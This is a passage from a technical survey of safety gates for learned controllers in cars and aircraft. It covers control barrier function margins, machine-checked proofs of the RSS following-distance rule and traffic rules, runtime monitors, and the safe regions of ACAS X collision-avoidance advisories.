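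A gate that takes the proposed action into account can do better. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, use a bound $\eta$ on how quickly $\dot h$ itself can fall. For a cycle time $T$ and a setting $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, their gate requires, in the sign convention used here,

$$\dot h \ge -\frac{\gamma}{T}h + \tfrac12 T\eta.$$

The margin at time $\tau$ after the check is then at least $(1-\gamma\tau/T)h + \tfrac12\eta\tau(T-\tau)$, and neither term is negative before the next check. For the car, with $h = 0.2d - v$ and $\gamma = 1$, the extra distance at 20 m/s is 3.01 m if the learned controller proposes full acceleration, 2.01 m if it proposes a steady speed and 1 cm if it proposes full braking. The car can therefore use nearly all of the 3 m, provided it brakes.

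The size of the margin depends heavily on the proof used to derive it. Breeden and colleagues compared their margin with an older formula that multiplies general bounds on rates of change. For a simulated unicycle that steers round an obstacle, checking every 0.1 s, the older formula adds $1.3\times10^{50}$ to the right-hand side of the condition, while theirs adds 0.13. At the boundary of the safe set, an improved version of the older formula loses at least 0.54 units of the set and theirs loses 0.013. Checking ten times as often cuts the first loss by a factor of ten and the second by a factor of a hundred. Only the gates using their new margin let the unicycle through a corridor 0.3 units wide. All these margins are provably safe, so a published floor may be far more cautious than the machine needs.

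*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that a short enough cycle exists but gives no usable number. It leaves out the formula for the cycle length because the formula's constants are hard to find in practice. Since the fallback also runs in cycles, *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) defines the safe set using a fallback that holds each command until the next update.

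Checking at intervals also affects the floor on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is 0.2 per second and the car is travelling at 20 m/s, staying within the limit takes all its braking and leaves none for the sampling term. Breeden and colleagues prove that an allowed action exists throughout the safe set if the actuators have some reserve and the cycle is short enough. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.19 per second leaves a reserve of 0.2 m/s², for which their formula allows cycles of up to about 1 s.

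### Margins for disturbances, sensors and models

*Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2023) combines several sources of error in one condition. In simplified notation, the gate requires

$$\dot h(\hat x,u) \ge -\alpha h(\hat x) + D\,\bar w + (L_1 + L_2\|u\| + L_3)\,e.$$

Here $\hat x$ is the gate's latest estimate of the state and $u$ is the action. The first added term is the largest disturbance $\bar w$ times its effect $D$ on the margin. The second term accounts for the largest possible distance $e$ between the estimate and the true state, whether from the sensors or from movement since the last check. The constants $L_1$ to $L_3$ bound how fast the parts of the condition change with the state.

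In the car example, a tailwind or slope that pushes the car forward at up to 0.5 m/s² leaves only 3.5 m/s² of reliable braking. The floor on $\alpha$ tightens from 0.2 to 0.175 per second, and the distance at 20 m/s grows from 100 m to 114 m. Sensor errors also add to the distance. If the car may be 1 m closer than measured and 0.2 m/s faster, a gate with $\alpha = 0.2$ per second needs 2 m more.

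If the designer leaves out the disturbance term, a disturbance that lowers $\dot h$ by up to $w$ can push the margin down to $-w/\alpha$. A *higher* decay rate $\alpha$ keeps the violation smaller, because outside the safe set the condition requires the machine to return at a rate proportional to $\alpha$. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows a similar effect in a 60-second car-following simulation with unexpected changes in road slope. Stricter settings of its barrier condition reduced the violation but required harder braking. A low $\alpha$ therefore cannot replace a margin that keeps the car inside the set.

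In a reachability filter, a threshold of $e$ is enough if the computed value function never exceeds the true one by more than $e$. If the value can also fall at a rate of up to $r$ between checks that are $T$ apart, the threshold must be at least $e + rT$. The margin of 0.82 for the toy vehicle in the first section is an $rT$ term. If the filter takes its fallback from the same inexact value function, $e$ must bound how far the computed value exceeds the safety margin that this fallback achieves, which may be lower than the best possible.

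A predictive filter plans a short sequence of actions at each step and accepts the learned action only if a safe plan can begin with it. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, allow for model error by shrinking the permitted range further at each step of the plan. At step $i$, the plan may use only a fraction $1-\epsilon_i$ of each limit, where

$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho^{\,i}}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}.$$

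The parameter $\epsilon$ reflects the size of the error, and $\rho$ reflects how slowly feedback corrects it. A simulated pendulum task used $\epsilon = 0.02$, $\rho = 0.99$ and plans of 20 steps. By the last step, the limits shrink by 38%, so a maximum angle of 185° becomes about 114°. With the same values, a plan of 58 steps would have no permitted range left.

The learning controller broke the limits without the filter, but with it the controller learned to swing the pendulum up in eight attempts without breaking any. The theorem states only that for every positive $\epsilon$ the filter can tolerate some small enough model error. Wabersich and Zeilinger found the values of $\epsilon$ and the model error by random simulation, so the proof supports the form of the margin, but the evidence for its size comes from the simulations.

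### Why any setting above the floor can be safe

With a floor, engineers do not need to verify whatever tunes the gate above it, even if a learned policy changes the settings while the machine is running. Suppose they have proved the gate safe at its floor, whichever of the allowed actions the machine receives. Suppose also that every more cautious setting allows only a subset of those actions. Then every action that reaches the machine would also have been allowed at the floor, so the original proof still applies however often the settings change.

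For a single barrier condition with a fixed margin function $h$, any action that meets $\dot h \ge -0.1h$ also meets $\dot h \ge -0.2h$ as long as $h$ is not negative, so the actions allowed at the lower $\alpha$ are a subset of those allowed at the higher one. Outside the safe set the relation reverses, because a lower $\alpha$ allows a slower return. The designer should therefore fix the return rate and let the tuner change $\alpha$ only inside the set. Sudden changes in $\alpha$ can also break the smoothness assumption in Ames and colleagues' theorem. Breeden and colleagues' proof suits a tuned gate better because it covers any sequence of actions that pass the check, each held for one cycle.

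The relation must also hold for all parameters together, and this can fail unexpectedly. A gate that controls acceleration may use the margin $m = \alpha d - v$ and a second rate $k$, which limits how fast $m$ may fall. The highest allowed acceleration is then $-\alpha v + k(\alpha d - v)$. At 15 m/s and 100 m from the wall, with $k$ at 0.1, the gate requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s² if $\alpha$ is 0.2. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.16 reduces the required braking to 2.3 m/s², because the speed limit $\alpha d$ is lower but also falls more slowly as the car approaches. If $k$ is at least 0.2, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.2 never makes the gate less cautious.

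RSS has a similar problem, because the value for the follower's own braking determines both the required gap and how hard the car must brake once the gap is too small. In the earlier example at 20 m/s, a gate set to 6 m/s² allows a gap of 16.5 m. Suppose a tuner lowers the value to 4 m/s² just as the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The lower value requires a longer gap, but the car is already only 16.5 m behind the leader, and the gate now requires only 4 m/s² of braking. If the car brakes no harder than that, it hits the leader, as in the earlier example with weak brakes. The designer can prevent this by letting the tuner change only the value used for the gap and keeping the required braking at 6 m/s².

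### Keeping an allowed action available

A setting that allows no action also satisfies the subset relation, so the safety argument needs an allowed action in every state the machine can reach, even just after the setting tightens. If a tuner lowers $\alpha$ to 0.1 when the car is at the 0.2 limit, 100 m from the wall at 20 m/s, the speed limit drops at once to 10 m/s. Even with full braking, the car exceeds the new limit for about 3.7 s. It can still stop with 50 m to spare, but a gate that passes on the learned action when it finds no allowed one could cause a crash.

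The gate can enforce the floor as a hard limit and apply the tighter setting only when some action meets it. Full braking is always allowed at the floor. Alternatively, the designer can limit how fast the setting tightens. At 10 m/s and 50 m from the wall, the car must brake at 2 m/s² to follow the 0.2 limit and has another 2 m/s² in reserve, so $\alpha$ may fall by up to 0.04 per second each second. At 20 m/s and 100 m, the car has no braking in reserve, so the setting must not tighten.

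Some gates are designed so that an allowed action exists at every setting. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) starts from a convex set in which a linear system can remain despite its actuator limits. The margin is one at the centre of the set and zero at its edge, and the gate requires the next margin to be at least $(1-s)$ times the current one. At the floor, $s=1$, the gate only keeps the system in the set; a value close to zero makes it intervene early. If the state is halfway to the edge, half the action that works at the corresponding edge point prevents the margin from falling. An allowed action therefore exists for every $s$, so the setting can change at any time. In a test on an electric motor drive, the gate needed at most 28 of the 150 microseconds in each cycle. The proof covers linear systems with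 convex limits, which excludes most driving and flight.

Several conditions may each allow an action but have none in common. *Feasibility of multiple robust control barrier functions for bounding box constraints* (2025) considers a system that must stay between two moving limits, despite a disturbance of up to $w$. Both barriers can hold together if the limits are at least

$$\frac{2w\,|v_{\text{rel}}|}{a_{\max}\,\alpha}$$

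apart, where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the speed relative to the limits and $a_{\max}$ the acceleration on which the barriers rely. With a disturbance of 0.5 m/s², a relative speed of 2 m/s and an acceleration of 4 m/s², the limits must be 2.5 m apart if $\alpha$ is 0.2 per second. At 0.1 per second, the more cautious setting, they must be 5 m apart. A gate can therefore need a limit on caution as well as a floor.

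The backup set method keeps an action available by building the fallback into the gate's condition. At each moment, the gate predicts the path the machine would take under the fallback. The whole path must stay within the constraints and end in a small backup set, which the fallback never leaves. Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025) apply this method in *Braking within Barriers* to a car braking with one side on ice, where full braking stops the car sooner but can spin it. They choose a backup set small enough that the fallback never reaches the brakes' limits inside it. Many earlier designs relied on physical intuition and did not necessarily prove that the fallback stays in its set. The theorem in *Braking within Barriers* still guarantees an allowed action only for suitable decay rates, and the software checks the predicted path only at selected moments.

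Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive filter stores its last safe plan. If it can't find a new 20-step plan, it searches for a 19-step one, which must exist because the rest of the old plan qualifies, apart from the allowance for model error. It shortens the plan again after each further failure. When no steps remain, the machine is in a known safe set and a simple controller takes over. The old plan qualifies only under the setting that produced it, so if a tuner tightens the limits in the meantime, the filter must use the earlier setting until the plan ends.

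Other methods change the condition. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) proposes barriers that adapt to changing control limits and applies them to adaptive cruise control. *Optimized Control Invariance Conditions for Uncertain Input-Constrained Nonlinear Control Systems* (2023) calculates the fastest rise in $h$ that the actuators can achieve in each state, and uses the lowest of these values at each level of $h$ to choose the decay function. It also describes earlier work that rescales this function during operation so that the gate always finds an action. Such rescaling loosens the gate when the machine has few available actions, so it must not reduce conservativeness below the floor.

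### The least restrictive safe switching rule

Some researchers search for the rule that gives the learned controller the most freedom without losing safety. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, first show why a popular rule is unsafe. Under this rule, the gate predicts what the learned controller will do and switches to the fallback only if the prediction breaks a constraint. By then, the machine may already have left the safe set. A longer prediction doesn't solve this in general, because the machine may pass through more harmless-looking states than the prediction covers before it collides.

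The safe version is the Simplex rule with a safe set that the fallback never leaves. Miller and colleagues call this a recoverable set. If the gate has no information about the learned controller's later behaviour, no safe rule with the same fallback can be less restrictive. Outside the largest recoverable set, the fallback eventually fails and the learned controller may do no better. Only a better fallback can enlarge this set, up to the largest possible safe set, which Hobbs and colleagues call the viability kernel.

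A gate matched to one particular learned controller can allow more. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, the learned controller leaves the recoverable set but always returns by itself. The recoverable-set rule never lets it act, although it would be safe forever. To find better rules, they reward the gate for each step on which it uses the learned controller, and replace the reward in every unsafe state with a penalty of

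$$-\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^n(1-\gamma)},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, $\gamma$ is the discount applied to later rewards and $n$ is the number of states. The penalty is large enough to outweigh everything the gate could gain by reaching danger. They prove that if the best achievable total is not negative, the rule that achieves it is both safe and optimal.

For their experiments, they replaced the number of states with the maximum number of steps in a run, up to 400, which gives a penalty of about 1,500 times the reward for one step. They then trained a neural network to do the switching. Training is not guaranteed to find the optimal rule, so the theorem does not prove this network safe. They kept the best-performing network among those that had been safe in evaluation, and compared it with a reachability-based gate in 100 randomised simulations of each scenario.

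| Scenario | Learned controller's share of the time, trained gate | Same, reachability gate |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 65% | 20% |
| Vehicle following a leader | 57% | 7% |
| The same with an obstacle | 53% | 78% |
| Aircraft among obstacles | 89% | 48% |
| Four followers in formation | 47% | 54% |

Neither gate had a violation in these runs, but no failures in 100 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. In separate runs of the vehicle-following scenario, the trained gate let the time to collision fall to about 90 milliseconds, while the reachability gate kept it to at least 150, so the trained gate leaves less room for the model errors described above. The trained gate also depends on the learned controller it was trained with, so engineers would have to test the gate again each time they retrain that controller, whereas a recoverable set remains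 valid for any controller.

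## Machine-checked proofs of driving gates

The floors in the last two sections come from derivations on paper, which can contain mistakes, as the corrections to the RSS distance show. Several research groups have checked driving rules with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules of logic.

### What a theorem prover adds

The RSS distance formula of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues depends on the follower braking less hard than the leader. They state this condition only mid-sentence in their proof, so an engineer who copies the formula can easily miss it. A theorem prover rejects any step that relies on such a condition unless the condition is among the theorem's assumptions or follows from them, so anyone who applies the theorem can see what it assumes.

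Provers have bugs, like other software. Isabelle, a widely used prover, guards against them by letting only a small kernel create theorems. As *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) explains, a bug in one of the many tools around the kernel can cause an error message but not a false theorem. KeYmaera X is a prover for machines that combine software with physical motion. *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022) notes that many of the proof techniques it uses had predecessors that turned out to be unsound, meaning they could "prove" false statements.

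A machine-checked proof is also easier to maintain than evidence from road testing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that road testing has to start again after any change to the planning software. After a change to a gate, engineers can rerun the prover to see which steps no longer hold.

### One formula for a gate

KeYmaera X uses differential dynamic logic, a language for systems in which a computer makes decisions at separate moments and the machine moves continuously in between. Its basic expression is $[\alpha]P$. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), this means that $P$ is true in every state that the system $\alpha$ can reach. A whole gate for car-following fits into one formula:

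$$\text{init} \rightarrow \left[(\text{ctrl};\ \text{motion})^*\right]\; x_r \le x_f$$

Here $x_r$ is the position of the follower's front bumper and $x_f$ is the position of the leader's rear bumper. If the initial conditions hold, the follower has not run into the leader after any number of rounds of choosing an action and then driving. The star stands for "any number of rounds", so the guarantee has no time limit.

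The formula lets the controller choose any action in the model's control envelope, which is the set of actions that the proof allows in each state, and the proof has to cover all of them. The controller may therefore be learned, as long as each of its decisions is inside the envelope. Many other safety properties of computer-controlled machines have the same form, as *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) points out.

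### The proof of the RSS rule

In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch fill in this formula for RSS. In the notation used earlier, the follower must start at least $d_{\min}$ behind the leader, the response time $\rho$ and the acceleration $a$ must be positive, and the two braking values must satisfy $0 < b_r < b_f$. Each round then offers two branches:

- **Free driving**, if the gap is at least $d_{\min}$. Both cars may choose any acceleration between $-b_f$ and $a$.
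- **Proper response**, if the gap is at most $d_{\min}$. The follower must brake at $b_r$ or harder, or stay where it is if it has stopped. The leader may do anything except brake harder than $b_f$.

The cars then move with the chosen accelerations for at most $\rho$, and neither changes direction. The motion may end at any moment within that time, so the proof covers every instant, not just the moments of decision. In this model a new acceleration takes effect at once, so if the gate decides every 0.1 s and the real brakes take 0.2 s to build up, the designer should enter a response time of at least 0.3 s.

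A prover cannot go through infinitely many rounds one by one. The proof instead uses a loop invariant, a statement that holds at the start, remains true after every possible round and implies safety. In this case, the follower is behind the leader and would also stop behind it:

$$x_r \le x_f \quad\text{and}\quad x_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2b_r} \;\le\; x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

The usual example values are a response time of 0.3 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader. With these values and both cars at 20 m/s, the follower needs 50 m to stop and the leader needs 25 m. The invariant therefore requires a gap of 25 m, while the gate starts to brake at 34.1 m. The follower can use up at most the 9.1 m difference in one round of free driving, so the invariant still holds when the round ends. It also holds after a round of proper response, because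 the follower's stopping point cannot move forwards and the leader's cannot move back.

A computer could in principle do the remaining arithmetic without help, but it would take too long. Strauss and Mitsch split the arithmetic into smaller lemmas by relating each term of the distance formula to a term in the equations of motion.

The proof does not cover the mid-braking gap, because the condition $b_r < b_f$ excludes it. When the follower's assumed braking is weaker than the leader's, a follower moving at least as fast as the leader needs more room to stop. If its stopping point is behind the leader's, it must therefore be behind the leader. This does not follow if the follower has the stronger brakes. In the earlier example, where the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader at 4 m/s², both cars reach 6 m/s at the same moment. The follower then needs 2.25 m to stop and the leader 4.5 m,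 so the follower's calculated stopping point can be behind the leader's even though it has already hit the leader. The condition applies to the values in the formula; the actual follower in the proved model may still brake harder than $b_r$, since this only keeps it further back.

Strauss and Mitsch also prove that $d_{\min}$ is optimal, meaning that any shorter gap allows at least one run that ends in a collision. At 34.0 m instead of 34.1 m, for instance, the follower hits the leader at about 1 m/s if it accelerates throughout the response time and then brakes at only 4 m/s², while the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The distance is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for the given values and response, whereas many of the barrier margins in the previous section were only sufficient.

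A second pair of theorems covers two cars approaching each other in one lane. Both must brake, and the formula uses the same braking value for each, unlike the original RSS rule. At 20 m/s each, a common value of 4 m/s² gives the 118 m calculated earlier. If the gate could rely on the car on the wrong side to brake at 6 m/s², the original rule would require only 101 m. Designers can apply the theorem by entering the lower value for both cars, but the required gap is then longer. Strauss and Mitsch leave sideways movement to later work because a car can reverse its sideways direction without first stopping to change gear.

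### Where the floors appear

The theorem holds for all values that meet its initial conditions. It covers a response time of 0.3 s and braking of 4 m/s², but also a response time of 0.001 s with braking of 40 m/s² for the follower and 50 m/s² for the leader. With the second set of values, the gate allows a gap of about one metre at 72 km/h. No ordinary car can brake that hard, so this gate would cause crashes even though its proof is correct.

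The proof therefore verifies the form of the gate and treats its numerical settings as assumptions. It relates the two braking values only by requiring the follower's to be lower than the leader's. Minimums for the response time, the acceleration and each braking value have to come from measurements, standards or a judgement about other drivers.

A prover can still help engineers find the assumptions they need. In *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) modelled several designs of the decision and control module for an automated driving feature that stays in its lane. They used KeYmaera X proofs to identify the conditions each design needs to be safe, then used these conditions to refine the requirements and define the operational design domain.

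In Strauss and Mitsch's model, the values also stay fixed throughout a run. A tuner may still lengthen the gap while the car is driving. The free-driving branch already permits braking at 4 m/s², so the tuned gate only chooses among actions the proof covers.

### From the proved envelope to running code

Logicians call this relation refinement. One program refines a second if every state the first can reach is also reachable by the second. The second program's safety proof then applies to the first as well. The argument in the previous section for settings above the floor uses the same idea.

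Strauss and Mitsch use refinement to turn the envelope into a runnable program, which must specify which branch to take at exactly $d_{\min}$, what acceleration to choose, how long each round lasts and when to stop. Their proved example is simple. In free driving, the follower always accelerates at the maximum rate and the leader always brakes at its maximum. This is useful for testing the worst case but unsuitable for carrying passengers.

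They then translate programs of this kind into Python and prove that the Python program reaches only states that the original could reach. If a simulation of the Python program ends in a collision, the formal model must contain the same fault. The proof of the translation is on paper and treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact. Strauss and Mitsch mention interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds, as a way to close this gap.

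A large neural network doesn't easily fit into this chain, because engineers would have to prove that everything it might output stays in the envelope. A gate avoids the need for that proof by checking each output as it comes.

### Monitoring the proved model

ModelPlex derives a runtime monitor from the proved model. The monitor is a formula for checking whether observed behaviour still fits the model. It tests whether some run of the model leads from one observed state to the next. If one does, and the proof covered the first state, it also covers the second. The theorem prover does the difficult reasoning in advance, so the car only has to insert measurements into an arithmetic formula.

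For car-following, with $a_r$ and $a_f$ as the newly chosen accelerations, the part of the monitor that checks decisions is true if either of these lines is true:

$$x_f - x_r \ge d_{\min},\quad -b_f \le a_r \le a,\quad -b_f \le a_f \le a$$

$$x_f - x_r \le d_{\min},\quad a_r \le -b_r \ \text{or}\ v_r = a_r = 0,\quad a_f \ge -b_f \ \text{or}\ v_f = a_f = 0$$

The full version also resets a clock and checks that neither car moves backwards. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 m, and the learned controller proposes to brake at 1 m/s². The first line is false because the gap is below 34.1 m, and the second requires braking of at least 4 m/s². The gate must therefore reject the proposal and brake harder.

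Strauss and Mitsch tested the monitor in simulation with a deliberately faulty controller that kept accelerating for one time step too long. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response would still have prevented the collision. The same set-up can expose a faulty model, because if two simulated cars collide without an earlier alarm, the model must have allowed the collision.

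The monitor also checks the leader. If the leader brakes at 9 m/s² when the gate assumes at most 8 m/s², the check fails and the proof no longer applies. An alarm at that point doesn't lengthen the gap, so a follower that starts 34.1 m behind and brakes at only 4 m/s² would still hit the leader at nearly 5 m/s. The alarm helps only if the car can brake harder than that and the fallback makes it do so.

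### Manoeuvres with a goal

RSS needs a separate rule for each driving scenario, and car-following is only one of them. Hasuo describes a rule as a condition that the car can check now, paired with a proper response that is safe if it starts while the condition holds. He also requires the response to respect general principles such as "don't cut in recklessly", because the proofs for other cars rely on this. These principles are informal, so he supports this requirement with an informal argument instead of a strict proof.

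To derive rules for more complicated manoeuvres, Hasuo and several colleagues developed a program logic called dFHL. Its statements have the form

$$[P]\;\alpha\;[Q] : S.$$

According to *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), this means that if $P$ holds when the manoeuvre $\alpha$ starts, then $\alpha$ ends, $Q$ holds at that point and $S$ holds throughout. For a driving rule, $P$ is the condition to check, $\alpha$ the proper response and $S$ the absence of collisions. The new part is $Q$, a goal such as stopping at a certain place. Proofs can also be combined, so if one manoeuvre leads from $A$ to $B$ and another from $B$ to $C$, the two in sequence lead from $A$ to $C$. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) describes how this lets researchers split a scenario into parts and prove each separately.

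Their main example is a car that has to pull over. It must leave its lane, merge between two cars in the next lane, move to the shoulder and stop at a target. If it considers only its distance from the car ahead, it can stay safe but never get out of its lane. The researchers therefore work backwards from the target. To stop there from 20 m/s with braking of 4 m/s², the car must be at least 50 m away when it reaches the shoulder. The condition for the last lane change combines this requirement with a safe distance from the car ahead, and the conditions for the earlier steps are derived the same way.

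These proofs were only partly automated, with the mathematics program Mathematica doing some of the calculations. They cover the fallback but not the switch between it and the learned controller. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa added the switch in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024). Event-B is a method for building a model in steps, in which engineers prove that each more detailed version still conforms to the simpler one. Their first version contains only the car's position, its speed and the condition to preserve. The second adds the learned controller, the fallback and the switching rule, and the third adds the exact sequence of cruising and braking that the fallback follows.

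The correct switching rule came out of the attempt to prove the second version. A decision to switch takes effect only in the next cycle, so the gate has to look two cycles ahead and assume full acceleration in both. Suppose a cycle lasts 0.1 s and the car approaches the target at 20 m/s, with the same acceleration and braking as before. In two cycles it could travel 4 m, and it would then need another 52 m to stop. The learned controller may therefore stay in charge only if the target is at least 56 m away. Looking only one cycle ahead would give 53 m, which is 3 m too short.

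Kobayashi and colleagues worked out the final stop and the move to the shoulder in detail and outlined the two earlier stages. They had to complete every proof by hand because the tool's automatic provers handled real numbers poorly. They also assumed that the learned controller obeys the speed limit on its own, so a real gate would have to enforce the limit separately.

### A verified checker for the distance rule

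The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires enough distance to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, but gives no figure. In *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (2016), Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff expressed this requirement in Isabelle for two cars that both brake at constant rates until they stop, and derived the distance from it.

If the follower stops before the point where the leader began to brake, the cars cannot collide. If it would stop level with the leader's stopping point or beyond it, they must collide. In the cases between, they collide only if the follower is faster, brakes harder and stops sooner than the leader, and the initial gap is no more than

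$$\frac{(v_r - v_f)^2}{2(b_r - b_f)}.$$

This is the mid-braking gap when the response time is zero. The proof appeared three years before Koopman and colleagues' paper and already contains the condition on stopping times that Sidorenko and colleagues later found missing from their rule. If the follower brakes at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s and the leader brakes at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s, comparing their stopping points gives a required gap of 6.25 m, but the cars need more than 12.5 m to avoid a collision.

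Isabelle generated a program from the proved definitions. If its inputs are exact, the program reports a distance as safe if and only if the braking cars would not collide. Rizaldi and colleagues ran it on 3.9 million data points from US Highway 101, using braking rates for dry roads, such as 7.84 m/s² for cars. The program took less than three minutes and rated 99.74% of the distances as safe.

That percentage depends heavily on the assumption that the follower reacts instantly. Under that assumption, two cars with equal speeds and equal brakes pass the check at any gap above zero. With a response time of one second, they would need a gap of 20 m at 20 m/s. Another version of the checker accounts for measurement error by accepting a range for each input, and it reports a distance as safe only if it can confirm this for the whole range. With an uncertainty of 0.125 in the inputs, it confirmed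 only 90.92% of the distances. It could not rule out a collision for the rest, though they may have been safe.

*Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to generating monitors for traffic rules. Rizaldi and Immler (2020) published the proofs of the distance checker under an open licence, so other researchers can run and reuse them.

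### Perception, friction and other drivers

| Work | Manoeuvres | Perception | Friction | Other drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and Mitsch | Following; head-on approach in one lane | Exact positions and speeds | No tyre model; included in the braking values | Leader brakes no harder than assumed; oncoming car also brakes |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | Move to the shoulder; stop at a target | Exact positions and speeds | Fixed braking values | Constant speed |
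| Rizaldi and colleagues | Both cars braking in one lane | Exact values, or known ranges | Dry-road values in the traffic test | Leader brakes at a known, constant rate |

Kobayashi and colleagues' pull-over model relies on the strongest assumption about other drivers. Their proof doesn't cover a car that slows down during the lane change, whereas the lead car in Strauss and Mitsch's model may speed up or brake freely within its limits.

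Perception errors are easier to include in a proof if they have a known limit, as with the sensor margins in the previous section. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest such a margin for the target's position. For ground robots, the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) describes proofs in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, that allow for imperfect sensors. A monitor cannot replace such a limit because it uses the same measurements. If the sensors report a gap of 36 m when the true gap is 30 m, the monitor accepts free driving.

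Tyre friction is harder to handle. Strauss and Mitsch note that if the model included it, the equations of motion would no longer have a simple exact solution, so the proof would need more advanced methods. A monitor that compares predicted and measured motion can detect weak brakes, but only after the car has started to brake. If the road allows braking at only 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 4 m/s², and the leader brakes at 8 m/s² when the gap is 34.1 m, the monitor can detect the error, but in the worst case the car still hits the leader at about 10 m/s (37 km/h).

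## Verification of aircraft collision avoidance logic and its neural network versions

Airliners cannot stop in flight, so two on a collision course have to avoid each other while moving. If neither the pilots nor air traffic control have separated them in time, an onboard system tells the pilot to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began developing the first such system, TCAS, in the 1970s after a series of mid-air collisions. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a large table of scores to choose its advice, and researchers have trained neural networks to replace that table where memory is limited. All these systems are meant to prevent a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other.

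### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

An advisory is an instruction to the pilot, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more". *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) lists 16 vertical advisories, plus "clear of conflict", which means the pilot does not need to act.

To build the table, the designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, a set of states with probabilities of moving between them after each possible action. They assign a large penalty to a near mid-air collision (NMAC) and a small one to each advisory. Dynamic programming then works backwards from later states to calculate the expected total score for every advisory in every state. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the stored scores and picks the advisory with the highest one. The penalty for alerting is a conservativeness parameter because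 a larger penalty makes the system wait longer before alerting the pilot.

The score table is too big for many aircraft. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the raw scores at hundreds of gigabytes. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also gives turning advisories, and its horizontal table still exceeds 2 GB after engineers shrank it by a factor of about 180. A recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. A neural network that reproduces the scores needs at most a few megabytes.

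Most published work on these networks uses either early ACAS Xu networks or two simplified open-source systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. VerticalCAS has nine networks, one for each previous advisory. HorizontalCAS has 40, one for each combination of five previous advisories and eight values of the time to closest approach. These networks are the learned controllers here, and the pilot carries out their commands.

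### The safe region of an advisory

For each advisory, Jeannin and colleagues worked out the states in which following it rules out an NMAC, and called these states the advisory's safe region. They did not try to prove the table correct.

Suppose the own aircraft must climb. In the slowest response that still complies, it accelerates upwards at a rate $a$ until it reaches the target climb rate $v_t$ and then holds that rate. If it starts at a climb rate $v$ below the target, its height after time $t$ is

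$$h_{\text{own}}(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac12 at^2 & \text{until it reaches } v_t,\\[2pt] v_t t - \dfrac{(v_t - v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards,}\end{cases}$$

with heights and climb rates measured relative to the intruder's straight path. The intruder starts at a horizontal distance $r$ and a relative height $h$, and the distance closes at a rate $r_v$. The state is safe if, at every future moment, either the aircraft are more than 500 ft apart horizontally or the own aircraft is more than 100 ft above the intruder:

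$$|r - r_v t| > 500 \quad\text{or}\quad h_{\text{own}}(t) > h + 100.$$

A pilot who climbs faster than this ends up higher, so the condition covers every way of complying. Jeannin and colleagues proved this in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Strauss and Mitsch used for the RSS rule. They also proved an equivalent version that doesn't refer to every future moment, so a computer can check a state with simple arithmetic. Encounters that are not exactly head-on need no separate proof. If the intruder's path passes 300 ft to one side, for example, the 500 ft radius shrinks to 400 ft and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

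The numbers in this condition set a minimum level of conservativeness. The ACAS X specification assumes that the pilot responds within 5 s and accelerates at at least g/4 (about 8 ft/s²). For an advisory that strengthens an earlier one, it assumes 3 s and g/3, because pilots typically comply better the second time.

Two aircraft are in level flight at the same height, closing head-on at 800 ft/s, when one pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s). If the pilot flies level for 5 s and then responds at g/4, that aircraft takes 10.6 s from the advisory to climb 100 ft. The two aircraft must therefore be about 8,900 ft apart when the advisory comes.

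| Assumption | Value | Change | Effect on the 8,900 ft | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot delay | 5 s | 1 s longer | +800 ft | lower bound |
| Pilot's acceleration after the delay | g/4 | g/8 | +1,200 ft | upper bound |
| Vertical limit of an NMAC | 100 ft | 200 ft | +3,200 ft | lower bound |
| Horizontal limit of an NMAC | 500 ft | 1,000 ft | +500 ft | lower bound |
| Acceleration the wrong way during the delay | none | g/2 | +27,300 ft | lower bound |

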